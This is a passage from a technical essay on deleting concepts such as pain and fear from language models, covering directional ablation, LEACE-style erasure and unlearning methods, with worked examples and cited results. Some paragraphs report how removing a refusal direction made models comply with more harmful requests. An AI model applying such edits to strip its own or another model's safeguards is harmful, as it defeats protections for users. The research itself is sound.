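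Kumar and colleagues call this disorganisation a *fractured entangled representation*. "Fractured" means the network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, each active in different contexts. "Entangled" means these pieces also influence unrelated behaviour. In their hypothetical example, the neurons that change hair colour in an image generator also change the leaves in the background. If language models represent concepts this way, deleting one direction for pain would leave other copies in place and damage unrelated abilities. But the evidence comes from networks that each produce a single image, so the extension to language models is a hypothesis. Kumar and colleagues also do not think gradient descent must always produce such representations.

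*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) identifies two directions in a language model that change its moral judgements when a researcher adds them to its activity. Deleting them at one layer had almost no selective effect, which suggests that the model also encodes the same information elsewhere. If so, a deletion that causes no damage may have removed very little of that information.

### The basic estimate

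Suppose that $v$ is the direction to delete, $u$ is the direction of another feature, both have length one, and the cosine between them is $c$. Deleting $v$ means subtracting from the network's activity whatever part of it lies along $v$. For $u$, that part is $c\,v$, so what remains is

$$u' = u - c\,v, \qquad \|u'\|^2 = 1 - 2c^2 + c^2 = 1 - c^2$$

Deleting a feature's direction removes a fraction $c^2$ of the squared length of another feature's direction $u$, where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them, whatever its sign. If five features were arranged in a regular pentagon, deleting one feature's direction would remove about 10% of the squared length of each neighbour and 65% of each of the other two. In an opposite pair, it would remove the partner entirely. Samanta and colleagues tested this in networks that stored 16 features in four dimensions, two of them in opposite directions.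 Deleting one of the pair raised the error on the other from 0.020 to 0.046.

Deleting one feature's direction from a large model should remove very little of an unrelated feature. The squares of a direction's cosines with a full set of perpendicular axes sum to 1, so in $d$ dimensions the average square is $1/d$. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016, and deleting one removes about 0.02% of the other's squared length.

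Deleting $k$ independent directions removes about $k/4096$ of a random feature. Deleting all 171 emotion vectors from the Claude study would remove at most about 4% of an unrelated feature in a model of this width. A developer would have to delete 2,048 directions to remove half of it.

Some directions in trained models overlap about as little as random ones. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, examined the output matrices of four families of language models, which have one vector per token. The average squared cosine between these vectors fell roughly in proportion to $1/d$, where $d$ is the model's width. They argue that this is one reason larger models perform better, since doubling the width about halves the interference. This scaling also implies that removing a single direction should do less accidental damage in a wider model.

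But an average over all pairs hides clusters. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, point out that moving the network's activity towards a cluster disturbs many features at once. If the features $f$ have length one, the average squared cosine between them and $v$ is

$$v^\top \Sigma\, v, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[f f^\top]$$

This equals $1/d$ if the features point evenly in all directions, and can be far larger if many of them lie close to $v$. Nobody can list all of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues compute $\Sigma$ from the model's activity on ordinary text. When they steered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, their measure of damage had a correlation below −0.9 with the model's accuracy across six benchmarks. Geometry can therefore predict a general decline in performance quite well, at least for steering in this model.

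There is also evidence that the angle between two particular features helps predict side effects. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 32 scales, such as beautiful to ugly and soft to hard, in two Llama models. They pushed the representation of a word along one scale and asked the model to place the word on another. The closer the two directions were, the more the answer shifted. For instance, pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" makes the model more likely to call it soft. The shifts were smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 3-billion one, but so were the effects on the steered scale, which suggests that the larger model is harder to steer in general.

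### Two answers for the pain direction

Pain and fear are related, so the random baseline does not apply to them. Tagliabue and colleagues measured the cosines between their main pain vector and their vectors for fear and negative emotion, averaged over the models they tested. They repeated the calculation with different comparison texts. Squaring the averages gives the predicted losses:

| What each vector subtracts | Cosine with fear | Predicted loss of fear | Cosine with negative emotion | Predicted loss of negative emotion |
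|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain: average of all five controls; the others: neutral text | 0.12 | 1.4% | 0.21 | 4% |
| All three: neutral text | 0.58 | 34% | 0.77 | 59% |
| All three: average of all five controls | 0.08 | 0.6% | 0.14 | 2% |

Tagliabue and colleagues used the construction in the first row for their experiments. On that row's figures, a developer could delete the pain direction and leave fear almost untouched. On the second row's figures, the same deletion would remove 34% of the fear vector's squared length and 59% of the negative emotion vector's, which would make the vectors 19% and 36% shorter.

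The difference comes from what is subtracted to compute the pain vector. Three of the five control categories (fear, negative emotion and bad states of the world) describe something aversive, so subtracting the average control removes much of the aversiveness that pain shares with them, as well as a little of what is specific to fear. Subtracting neutral text leaves both in.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that pain, fear, negative emotion and bad states of the world each consist of a shared aversive part, $a$, and a part of their own: $p$, $f$, $e$ and $w$. Bodily sensation has only its own part, $s$, and neutral text has none. Let all these parts have length one and lie at right angles. Measured against neutral text, pain is $a + p$ and fear is $a + f$, and their cosine is 0.5. The average of the five controls is $0.6a + 0.2(f + e + w + s)$, so subtracting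 it from pain leaves

$$0.4a + p - 0.2(f + e + w + s)$$

The cosine between this vector and fear is 0.12, so the predicted loss of fear falls from 25% to 1.5%, although the network has not changed.

Both figures are correct, because the two vectors describe different deletions. In the example, deleting $a + p$ removes everything that distinguishes pain from neutral text. Deleting the cleaner vector removes only about three quarters of it, and most of what remains is the shared aversive part. This second deletion spares fear partly because it also leaves some of what makes pain aversive.

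Which vector to delete therefore depends on the purpose. A developer who wants a model to stop representing pain but still recognise threats should prefer the cleaner vector. If the aim is to prevent suffering, however, deleting that vector would not be enough, because it would leave most of the negative valence in place, and on Metzinger's account negative valence is one of the conditions for suffering. Removing the valence as well would bring the side effects closer to the larger losses.

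Sadness provides a partial check on this explanation. It was not among the five controls, so it was not subtracted from the pain vector, and its cosine with pain under the original construction is 0.38. The predicted loss is 14%, ten times the loss predicted for fear. Some of the difference is probably due to meaning, since sadness is closer than fear to grief and other psychological pain.

A more careful cut could delete the whole of $v$ and still preserve another direction $u$ exactly, by subtracting along a slanted line instead of a perpendicular one. Samanta and colleagues show that any linear cut of this kind must stretch activity in some direction by a factor of at least

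$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - c^2}}$$

At a cosine of 0.58, the factor is 1.23. At 0.77 it is 1.57, so protecting negative emotion from the second pain vector would distort some other part of the network's activity by more than half. If the two directions coincide or are exactly opposite, no linear edit can remove one and keep the other.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

The $c^2$ figure applies to text that expresses the remaining feature but not the deleted one. When text expresses both, the deletion also removes the interference between them. If fear and pain are present with strengths $f_u$ and $f_v$, the dot product with the fear direction is $f_u + c f_v$ before the pain direction is removed and $f_u(1 - c^2)$ afterwards. With a cosine of 0.12 and both strengths at 1, it falls from 1.12 to 0.99, a drop of 12% instead of 1.4%. This may be harmless if later layers treat the extra 0.12 as noise,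 but it matters if they rely on it, as Prieto and colleagues' network relied on "December" to reconstruct "Christmas".

A large overlap between two features' directions may do no harm. Garg and colleagues distinguish the direction in which a network writes a feature from the direction along which a later layer reads it. The network can keep two features apart even when their writing directions are close together, as long as each reading direction is nearly at right angles to the other feature's writing direction.

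For example, suppose the network represents pain as $(1, 0)$ and fear as $(0.6, 0.8)$. Their cosine is 0.6, so deleting pain should remove $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of fear. But if a later layer reads fear along $(0, 1.25)$, its reading is $0.8 \times 1.25 = 1$ before the deletion and still 1 afterward, when fear has become $(0, 0.8)$. A layer that reads a feature mainly through the feature's overlap with the deleted direction will instead lose far more than a fraction $c^2$ of its reading.

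The ordinary cosine may not be the right measure of overlap. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) builds on a theory in which two concepts are separable if changing one does not affect the other. In that theory, separable concepts lie at roughly right angles only under a suitable inner product, a way of measuring angles that accounts for the network's geometry. Two separable features could therefore look entangled under the ordinary cosine.

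In the most direct test, the angles between steering directions predicted side effects poorly. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards one behaviour at a time and had another model score the resulting text for 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, conciseness and refusal. Between a third and a half of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, which agrees with the estimate for unrelated features. The cosines between the steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23%.

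Part of the problem is that side effects often depend on which of two traits is steered. Cosine similarity, like any measure of similarity between two vectors, is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of traits with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

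Ong and colleagues got better forecasts by estimating how later layers transform a change. They used ordinary text to fit a matrix $M$ that predicts activity four to five layers later, and trained a probe $r$ for each behaviour at that later layer. The predicted effect of steering along $v$ is then $r \cdot Mv$. For the largest tenth of predicted effects, the predicted sign was correct 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

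These results conflict less with Kozlowski and Boutyline's than they seem to. Asking for a single word's place on a scale tests something close to the representation, while thoroughness in a long answer depends on many later steps, each of which can amplify, cancel or redirect the original change. Both studies added directions instead of deleting them, so neither directly tests the side effects of deletion. But reasoning and planning are more like thoroughness than like a word rating, so the angles between directions are probably a poor guide to how much of those abilities would remain after a deletion.

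Geometry also doesn't show whether the model computes one feature from another. Suppose a model represents a character's fear along one direction, and its prediction that the character will run away along a perpendicular one. The cosine between them is zero, so the estimate implies that deleting the fear direction won't affect the prediction. But if a later layer computes the prediction from the fear, the deletion removes that layer's input, and the model may no longer expect the character to run.

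## Removing a concept by projection

The simplest way to remove a feature is to subtract its direction from the network's activity while the network runs. If $v$ is the vector for fear, scaled to length one, and $h$ is the residual stream at some token, the edited stream is

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

The dot product $v \cdot h$ measures how far $h$ extends along the fear direction, and the formula subtracts that component. The component along $v$ is then zero for every text, frightened or calm, and everything perpendicular to $v$ is unchanged. Researchers call this directional ablation. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses it to remove biases from models that score other models' answers, and adds a factor that sets how much of the component to subtract. To remove several directions together, it first makes them perpendicular to one another so that no part is subtracted twice.

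One direction can carry a large share of an emotional feature. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a direction that runs from negative to positive sentiment. When they removed it from a model classifying one-sentence film reviews, the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Removing the direction only at the commas accounted for nearly half of that loss (36% of the accuracy above chance). The model stores the sentiment of a clause at the punctuation mark after it, so an edit that covered only the emotional words would have missed this information.

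A developer can make the same edit permanent by changing the weights. If the matrix $W$ writes an MLP's output to the stream, the edited matrix is

$$W' = (I - v v^\top)\,W$$

and the MLP can no longer write anything along $v$. *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (2023) applies this to gender bias. It proves that, if training has already fitted $W$ by least squares, no other matrix that avoids the removed directions fits better. Editing every matrix and constant that adds to the stream, including the tokens' initial vectors, would keep the fear reading at zero throughout the network.

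### Zero, the mean or a limit

Zero may be an unusual value for the network. Suppose the fear reading is about 20 on calm text and 26 on frightened text. Setting both to zero removes the difference, but it also moves the stream somewhere it never goes in normal use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes this point about ablation in general: there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state. The usual alternative is to replace the reading with its average $m$ over some reference texts:

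$$h' = h - (v \cdot h - m)\,v$$

If $m$ is 21, frightened and calm texts become equally indistinguishable along $v$, but the stream stays close to its normal range.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. *Deletion* is the loss of information the network would have used. *Spoofing* is the insertion of false information, which can make the network treat the input as a different one, or put later layers in a state that did not occur in training. Replacing a value with a constant deletes the same information whichever constant is used, so if one constant does more damage than another, the excess must come from spoofing.

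One study searched for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces the output of each attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero and 33% as much as the mean. Most of the apparent damage from removing a typical component therefore came from the replacement value. A large drop in reasoning after setting a fear feature to zero could have the same cause.

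*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that, in the image-recognition networks it examines, setting a feature to zero did significantly less damage than setting it to its mean. This may be because features in such networks are often inactive, so zero is a common value for them.

Replacing a feature's activity with its mean also keeps part of the feature. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this deletes whatever varies across the reference texts and preserves whatever is constant. If the reference texts were all frightening stories, the fear feature would be moderately active on every text. A developer who wants to reduce fear should take the mean from neutral text.

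A gentler option is to limit the feature's readings. The developer picks a maximum, say 22, and lowers only the readings above it, so calm text passes through unchanged. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a similar limit, but a minimum, to keep models in their Assistant character. A limit prevents extreme readings but otherwise leaves the feature in place.

### Why cuts at the last layer misfire

Directional ablation is erratic in practice. It has almost no effect on some models and makes others repeat themselves endlessly. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, explain both failures for cuts made after the last layer, where only a rescaling step and the unembedding matrix remain. At that point, removing $v$ changes the scores of the possible next tokens by a simple rule. Up to a positive factor that does not affect their order, the new scores are

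$$\text{old scores} - \sqrt{d}\;\frac{h \cdot v}{\|h\|}\; f$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $f$ is a fixed list with one number per token. For a sadness direction, the list lowers words such as "melancholy" and "loneliness". The fraction is the cosine between the stream and $v$, and it determines how strongly the cut acts on a given text.

The streams at the last layer all point in roughly the same direction, whatever the text is about. If $v$ overlaps with this common direction, projecting out $v$ also changes the token scores on ordinary text. When that change exceeds the normal spread of the scores, the same few tokens score highest at every step and the output breaks down. Because $v$ has a fixed length, the overlap also leaves less of it to distinguish the target texts, so the projection can remove too little of the concept.

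Dang and Ngo's correction is to remove the common direction from $v$ before using it. If $\mu$ is the average direction of ordinary text, with length one, the corrected vector is

$$v_c = \frac{v - (v \cdot \mu)\,\mu}{\|v - (v \cdot \mu)\,\mu\|}$$

Dang and Ngo developed the method on refusal. Llama-3.2-3B still began 86% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal after the standard cut, but only 19% after the corrected cut. In Gemma-2-9B, the corrected cut reduced the share of answers that broke down from 50% to 1%. They also tried keeping $v$ and replacing the reading with its mean on ordinary text. This was sometimes more effective against refusals, but in the three models with the largest overlaps it rewrote 39 to 46 percentage points more of the answers to harmless requests.

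They then repeated the procedure for four emotions in eight models. For each emotion they used 120 stories that convey it without naming it, and subtracted the average activity for the other three emotions. Before generating any new text, they calculated how often each cut would change the model's first choice of next token, both in stories about the target emotion and in stories about the other three. Averaged over the eight models, the results were:

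| Emotion removed | Standard cut: its own stories | Standard cut: the other three | Corrected cut: its own stories | Corrected cut: the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 18% | 19% | 11% | 8% |
| Sad | 13% | 12% | 8% | 7% |
| Angry | 18% | 16% | 12% | 9% |
| Afraid | 15% | 11% | 9% | 7% |

The standard cut was hardly selective. The correction roughly halved the changes to the other emotions' stories but also weakened the effect on the target.

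The emotions themselves mostly remained. When three of the models wrote new stories under a full-strength cut, a judge model recognised the intended emotion in only 2.9 percentage points fewer of them on average. Tripling the strength of the corrected cut removed 60% of the words for happiness, sadness and fear. It also lowered recognition of those emotions by 19 points and changed more than half of the answers to unrelated requests. Anger barely changed at any strength. Its direction mostly affected closing quotation marks, because angry characters shout, and when that direction was removed, the models expressed the anger in the narration instead of the dialogue.

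Dang and Ngo conclude that removing a concept at the last layer can control a behaviour that depends on a few tokens, such as the start of a refusal, but only weakens one that is spread over a whole text. The earlier layers still represent the emotion and can use it to decide what happens in the story. The experiment therefore tests the removal of emotional wording, and provides little evidence about what the model would lose without the representation.

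### Removing every linear trace

Zeroing one direction does not guarantee that the concept is gone. In the earlier cleaning example, the difference between the averages for emotional and unemotional text was $(3, 2)$, and cleaning turned it into $(3, 0)$. Deleting the cleaned direction removes the first coordinate but leaves an average difference of 2 in the second, which a simple classifier could use to tell the two kinds of text apart.

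Concept erasure changes a model's representations so that a classifier can't detect a chosen concept in them. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced the best-known early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The researcher trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, removes the direction it relies on, and repeats both steps until a new linear classifier does no better than guessing. A later method, R-LACE, trains a projection against a classifier that learns to recover the concept.

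*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to test which grammatical information the language model BERT needs to predict words. Removing a word's part of speech from the last layer required deleting 264 of its 768 dimensions and lowered accuracy from 94% to 62%. Removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 90%, so most of the loss came from the choice of directions. To remove a word's grammatical relation to other words, INLP deleted 738 dimensions, and accuracy fell to 7%. But removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12%, so the drop is only weak evidence that BERT needs this information.

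Elazar and colleagues also found that a classifier could identify the starts of phrases from the last layer with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information did not make word prediction worse. Similarly, detecting fear in a model's activity does not prove that later layers use that information.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, along the raw difference between the two averages, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the relations between unrelated words less than INLP did.

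### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed why one projection is enough. They call a concept *linearly guarded* if no linear predictor using the activity can do better than one that gives the same answer for every text. This has to hold for every convex loss, a class of error measures that includes the ones normally used to train classifiers. They proved that a concept is linearly guarded exactly when the average activity is the same for every value of the concept.

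If frightened and calm texts have the same average activity, no linear predictor can do better than a constant. A linear predictor's average output for each group depends only on that group's average activity, so its average output is the same for both. With a convex loss, replacing varying outputs by their average never increases the expected error, so a constant does at least as well. Conversely, if the averages differ, a predictor whose output varies slightly along the direction of that difference beats the constant.

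Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activity least. For a yes-or-no concept such as fear, its formula reduces to

$$h' = h - \frac{\sigma^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \bar h)}{\sigma^\top \Sigma^{-1} \sigma}\;\sigma$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activity, $\Sigma$ is the activity's covariance matrix, and $\sigma$ is the activity's covariance with the concept. The vector $\sigma$ points along the difference between the two averages, and the fraction estimates how much of $\sigma$ to subtract from a given text's activity. Ordinary projection makes this estimate with the same vector that it subtracts, whereas LEACE accounts for how the coordinates vary together. The result is a slanted cut, like the ones discussed for protecting a second direction.

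"Least" refers to the average squared distance between the old and new activity. LEACE minimises this for every squared distance that comes from an inner product, including the ordinary one. It may still not do the least damage to the model's abilities, because a small change can affect later layers more than a large one.

In practice, LEACE alters representations much less than earlier methods. To erase parts of speech from BERT, it removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between how often it recognised women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the edited representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap again, to 0.158.

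They also erased parts of speech from every layer of several language models. Later layers can reintroduce a concept, and each edit changes their input, so the researchers started at the first layer and fitted each edit to the output of the layers already edited. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the average prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no visible effect. An older erasure method that doesn't adjust for correlated coordinates raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 from predicting each token by its frequency alone. A study that used only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

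### When the concept and the task are correlated

Even the smallest edit that removes a concept can do damage if the concept tends to occur together with something useful. For example, removing fear could make a network worse at recognising danger. Suppose half of all texts describe danger, half describe fear, and 90% describe both or neither. The network has two dimensions. The first coordinate is 1 for danger and −1 for safety, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second is 1 for fear and −1 for calm.

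The two features lie at right angles, so the angle-based estimate predicts no side effects. But a researcher has to find the fear direction from examples, and 90% of the frightened texts also describe danger. The average activity is $(0.8, 1)$ for the frightened texts and $(-0.8, -1)$ for the calm texts, so the difference points partly along the danger coordinate. LEACE multiplies $(0.8, 1)$ by the second coordinate, which measures fear, and subtracts the result, so an activity of $(x, y)$ becomes $(x - 0.8y,\; 0)$.

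| Text | Share of texts | Danger reading before | Danger reading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger and fear | 45% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Danger without fear | 5% | 1 | 1.8 |
| Fear without danger | 5% | −1 | −1.8 |
| Neither | 45% | −1 | −0.2 |

The readings leave out the noise. Frightened and calm texts now have the same average, zero, as the theorem requires. The edit also reduced the covariance between the first coordinate and danger by 64%, which is the square of the 0.8 correlation between fear and danger. The sign of the first coordinate identified danger correctly in 98% of texts before the edit and does so in 69% now, where guessing would give 50%. All of the lost accuracy is in the common cases, where fear and danger agree.

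Ordinary projection along the same direction would leave exactly the same information but move the activity further, by an average squared distance of 1.88 instead of 1.64.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. It uses $\beta$, the probability of danger in frightened texts minus its probability in calm ones, which here is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. If dangerous and safe texts are equally far apart in both groups, and the edit preserves that distance, the edit multiplies the gap between the common cases by $1 - \beta$ and the gap between the unusual cases by $1 + \beta$. In the example, the first gap falls from 2 to 0.4 and the second rises from 2 to 3.6.

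The edit in this example also leaves fear recoverable. Among dangerous texts, the frightened ones now score 0.2 and the calm ones 1.8. A later layer that learns about the danger from another token could use this difference to recover the fear, and a cut-off halfway between the two values would classify about 95% of each group correctly. A proof by He and colleagues shows that if concept and task are correlated, no edit can hide the concept from linear predictors both overall and among texts with the same task label, unless it also removes every linear trace of the task.

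### Sparing the task

He and colleagues therefore change the goal. Their version of LEACE gives frightened and calm texts the same average among dangerous texts, and does the same separately among safe ones. In the example, it would delete only the second coordinate. Danger would remain readable in 98% of texts, and that reading would still predict fear correctly in 88%, since the two usually go together. Whether this counts as removal depends on the purpose. The method removes what the network represents about fear beyond what follows from the danger, but a later layer could still guess fear from danger.

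They tested the method on image-recognition models. In one dataset, 88% of chest X-rays with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube. Erasing information about the tube with ordinary LEACE made collapsed lungs harder to detect. The new version recovered most of that loss. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it left about as much information about the tubes as ordinary LEACE did. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes, such losses followed the predicted pattern.

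Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) describe another method, SPLICE, in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. It removes the same direction as LEACE but sets the angle of the projection so that the covariance between the activity and a chosen task stays exactly the same. This works unless the task and the concept covary with the activity along the same direction.

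SPLICE doesn't bring back lost information. Holstege and colleagues prove that a new linear classifier trained on the edited activity, without a penalty on large weights, makes the same predictions as it would after LEACE. In the example, SPLICE would multiply the remaining signal by about 2.8, which restores the average gap between dangerous and safe texts but enlarges the noise by the same factor. The sign would still correctly show whether a text is dangerous in only 69% of cases. The slant matters more for a language model, because its later layers aren't retrained and are tuned to signals of a certain size. But SPLICE protects only the tasks that somebody has thought of and labelled, and "reasoning" has no single label.

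### The limits of perfect erasure

A nonlinear classifier may still be able to detect a concept that is linearly guarded. Suppose calm texts all read 0 along some direction, while half of the frightened texts read 1 and the other half −1. Both groups average zero, so the concept is linearly guarded, but distance from zero separates them perfectly. Two neurons can compute that distance, one responding to positive values and the other to negative ones. The MLPs in a language model could therefore still use a concept that LEACE has erased.

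*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much information can remain when the concept is hidden from every possible reader. If $X$ is the original activity and $A$ is the concept, the most that any such edit can keep is

$$H(X \mid A)$$

the uncertainty about the activity that remains for someone who already knows the concept. Imagine a network with eight equally common states, four frightened and four calm. It carries three bits of information, and a perfect edit can keep two. An edit that keeps more must reveal at least the excess about the concept.

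By this bound, removing a yes-or-no concept need never lose more than one bit of information. The bound assumes a finite set of possible activities and a concept that each activity fully determines, and some data do not allow an edit to reach it. It also counts all information equally, regardless of how useful it is to later layers. In the example, a perfect edit could merge each frightened state with a calm one. Later layers might continue almost as before if each pair differed only in fear, but the two remaining bits could be useless to them if the edit merged unrelated states.

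Existing methods for preventing non-linear classifiers from recovering a concept often fail. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) shows that suitable classifiers can still partly recover concepts such as gender after earlier non-linear erasure methods have been applied. The paper's method, Obliviator, looks for smooth functions of the activity that correlate with the concept and reshapes the activity in small steps until none remain. At each step, it tries to keep the information needed for a chosen task.

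Akbari and colleagues find that stronger protection reduces task performance, but less so in more capable models, whose representations separate concepts better. However, Obliviator trains new networks to transform the activity, and the later layers of a language model, which were trained on the old representation, might not be able to use the new one. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking all non-linear readers without destroying other information is infeasible without detailed knowledge of how the data arise. In the worst case, the activity could contain the concept in encrypted form.

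### Choosing a method

| Method | What it guarantees | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting one direction | Every text has the same reading along it | The concept survives in other directions, and zero may be an abnormal value |
| Replacing with the mean | The same | The average level of the feature remains |
| Setting a limit | The reading never passes the limit | The feature still works below it |
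| Corrected cut at the last layer | The cut's average effect on ordinary text is near zero | Earlier layers keep the feature |
| INLP | The classifiers trained on the data no longer beat guessing | It may delete hundreds of dimensions |
| LEACE | No linear predictor beats a constant | Correlated abilities suffer, and non-linear traces remain |
| SPLICE | The same, with one task's covariance unchanged | It protects only labelled tasks and can amplify noise |
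| LEACE within task groups | No linear predictor beats a constant among texts with the same task label | The task still predicts the concept |
| Obliviator | None in practice, though it targets non-linear readers too | Later layers may not be able to read the result |

The guarantees for LEACE and its variants are exact only on the data used to fit the edit. He et al. show that the squared difference left over on new data grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples. An edit fitted to short stories about fear also has no guarantee for conversations, where the model may represent fear differently.

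Hiding a concept from classifiers and changing what a model does are also separate goals. In Dang and Ngo's experiments on refusal, the direction that best distinguished harmful from harmless requests was the least effective one to remove. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 24% of harmful requests after that direction was removed, compared with 51% after removal of the ordinary difference-of-means direction. A developer who wants a model to behave less fearfully should therefore choose a direction by its effect on behaviour. For a developer who wants the model not to represent fear at all, LEACE is the better starting point, though it also removes whatever the network has learned to associate with fear.

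## Removing a capacity by further training

Unlearning requires only two collections of text, a forget set that draws on the unwanted ability and a retain set that the model should still handle well. Unlike with projection, the developer doesn't need a vector to delete or have to know where the ability is stored, because training determines which parameters change. But if both sets depend on the same parameters, changes that help remove the ability tend to hurt performance on the retain set, and vice versa.

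### Three methods

A language model's usual training loss is the cross-entropy (CE). This is the average of $-\log p$ over all tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Ordinary training lowers this loss, and *gradient ascent* raises it on the forget set. Since $-\log p$ has no upper limit, gradient ascent alone could eventually ruin the model's ability to write anything. Most versions therefore train on the retain set at the same time. Weighted gradient ascent minimises

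$$\text{CE}(\text{retain}) - \lambda\,\text{CE}_w(\text{forget})$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the developer will pay for forgetting. The subscript $w$ means that each forget token counts with a weight of $p^\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, a token that the model predicts with probability 0.9 has a weight of 0.99, and one with probability 0.001 has a weight of 0.5. The training therefore concentrates on what the model knows best.

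*Weight-divergence regularisation* doesn't train on the forget set at all. It minimises

$$\text{CE}(\text{retain}) - \lambda \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2}$$

where $\theta_i$ are the network's $n$ parameters and $\theta_{0,i}$ are their original values. The second term rewards the parameters for moving away from where they started, while the first keeps performance on the retain text high. Nothing protects abilities that the retain text doesn't exercise. If that text contained few conversations or stories, theory of mind could disappear along with the target.

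*Representation misdirection for unlearning*, or RMU, acts on the network's internal activity. The developer picks one layer and a random direction $u$, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \beta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the layer's activity on text $x$, and $h_{\theta_0}(x)$ is its activity before unlearning. The first term pushes activity on forget text towards a meaningless vector of length $c$, and the second keeps activity on retain text close to its original value. Later layers keep their parameters but receive useless input when the model processes forget text.

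### A controlled test of entanglement

Researchers have long suspected that unlearning does more damage when the forget and retain sets share structure inside the network. Earlier experiments tested this only indirectly, because they varied the data or the unlearning method, not the model. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied the model in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*.

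One study trained six models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology articles, 3.7% of the tokens, were the forget set. Medicine, chemistry and the environment counted as adjacent subjects, and everything else was the retain set.

To separate biology from the rest, they used *selective gradient masking*, a training method that Shilov, Cloud and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). It reserves a small part of every layer for biology, in this case one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. The method treats different articles differently during training:

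- Biology articles pass through the whole network, but only the reserved part learns from them.
- For a random tenth of the other articles, the reserved part is off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
- All remaining articles train the whole network as usual.

The six models were trained with masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training. To check that it had worked, Wybitul and colleagues averaged the final layer's activity over each text and measured in three ways how far the biology texts lay from the others. More masking led to more separation, with the largest increase between 40% and 60%.

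They applied all three unlearning methods to every model, using four to six settings and five random seeds for each. A run stopped once the model did slightly worse on biology than one trained without any biology articles. To compare the models at the same level of forgetting, they looked at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, this means that the probability of the correct next token had fallen to about two thirds of its earlier value (as a geometric mean). The cost was the rise in loss on the other subjects:

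| Method | Cost to retained subjects in the most entangled model, relative to the most separated models | Cost to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as high | About 4 times as high |
| Weight-divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times as high, with overlapping error margins | Higher, with overlapping error margins |
| RMU | About 4 times as high | No clear difference |

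RMU did roughly a hundred times less damage to retained subjects than weight-divergence regularisation, so the fourfold difference under RMU is between two very small losses. The model with 20% masking was also an exception under RMU, doing about as well as the most separated models.

The data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, so the differences in collateral damage must come from the models. This is good evidence that entanglement causes the damage, but it is not conclusive. As Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge, masking may have changed other properties of the models too. In particular, masking concentrates knowledge of biology in a few parameters, which might make that knowledge easier to remove regardless of how separate its representations are.

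The experiment also provides little evidence of how large the effect would be for emotions. The models are tiny by current standards, and biology is a body of knowledge with its own vocabulary. The only measure of damage was the loss on Wikipedia text, which might barely change even if a model became much worse at reasoning or at working out what somebody believes.

### When the text to keep resembles the text to forget

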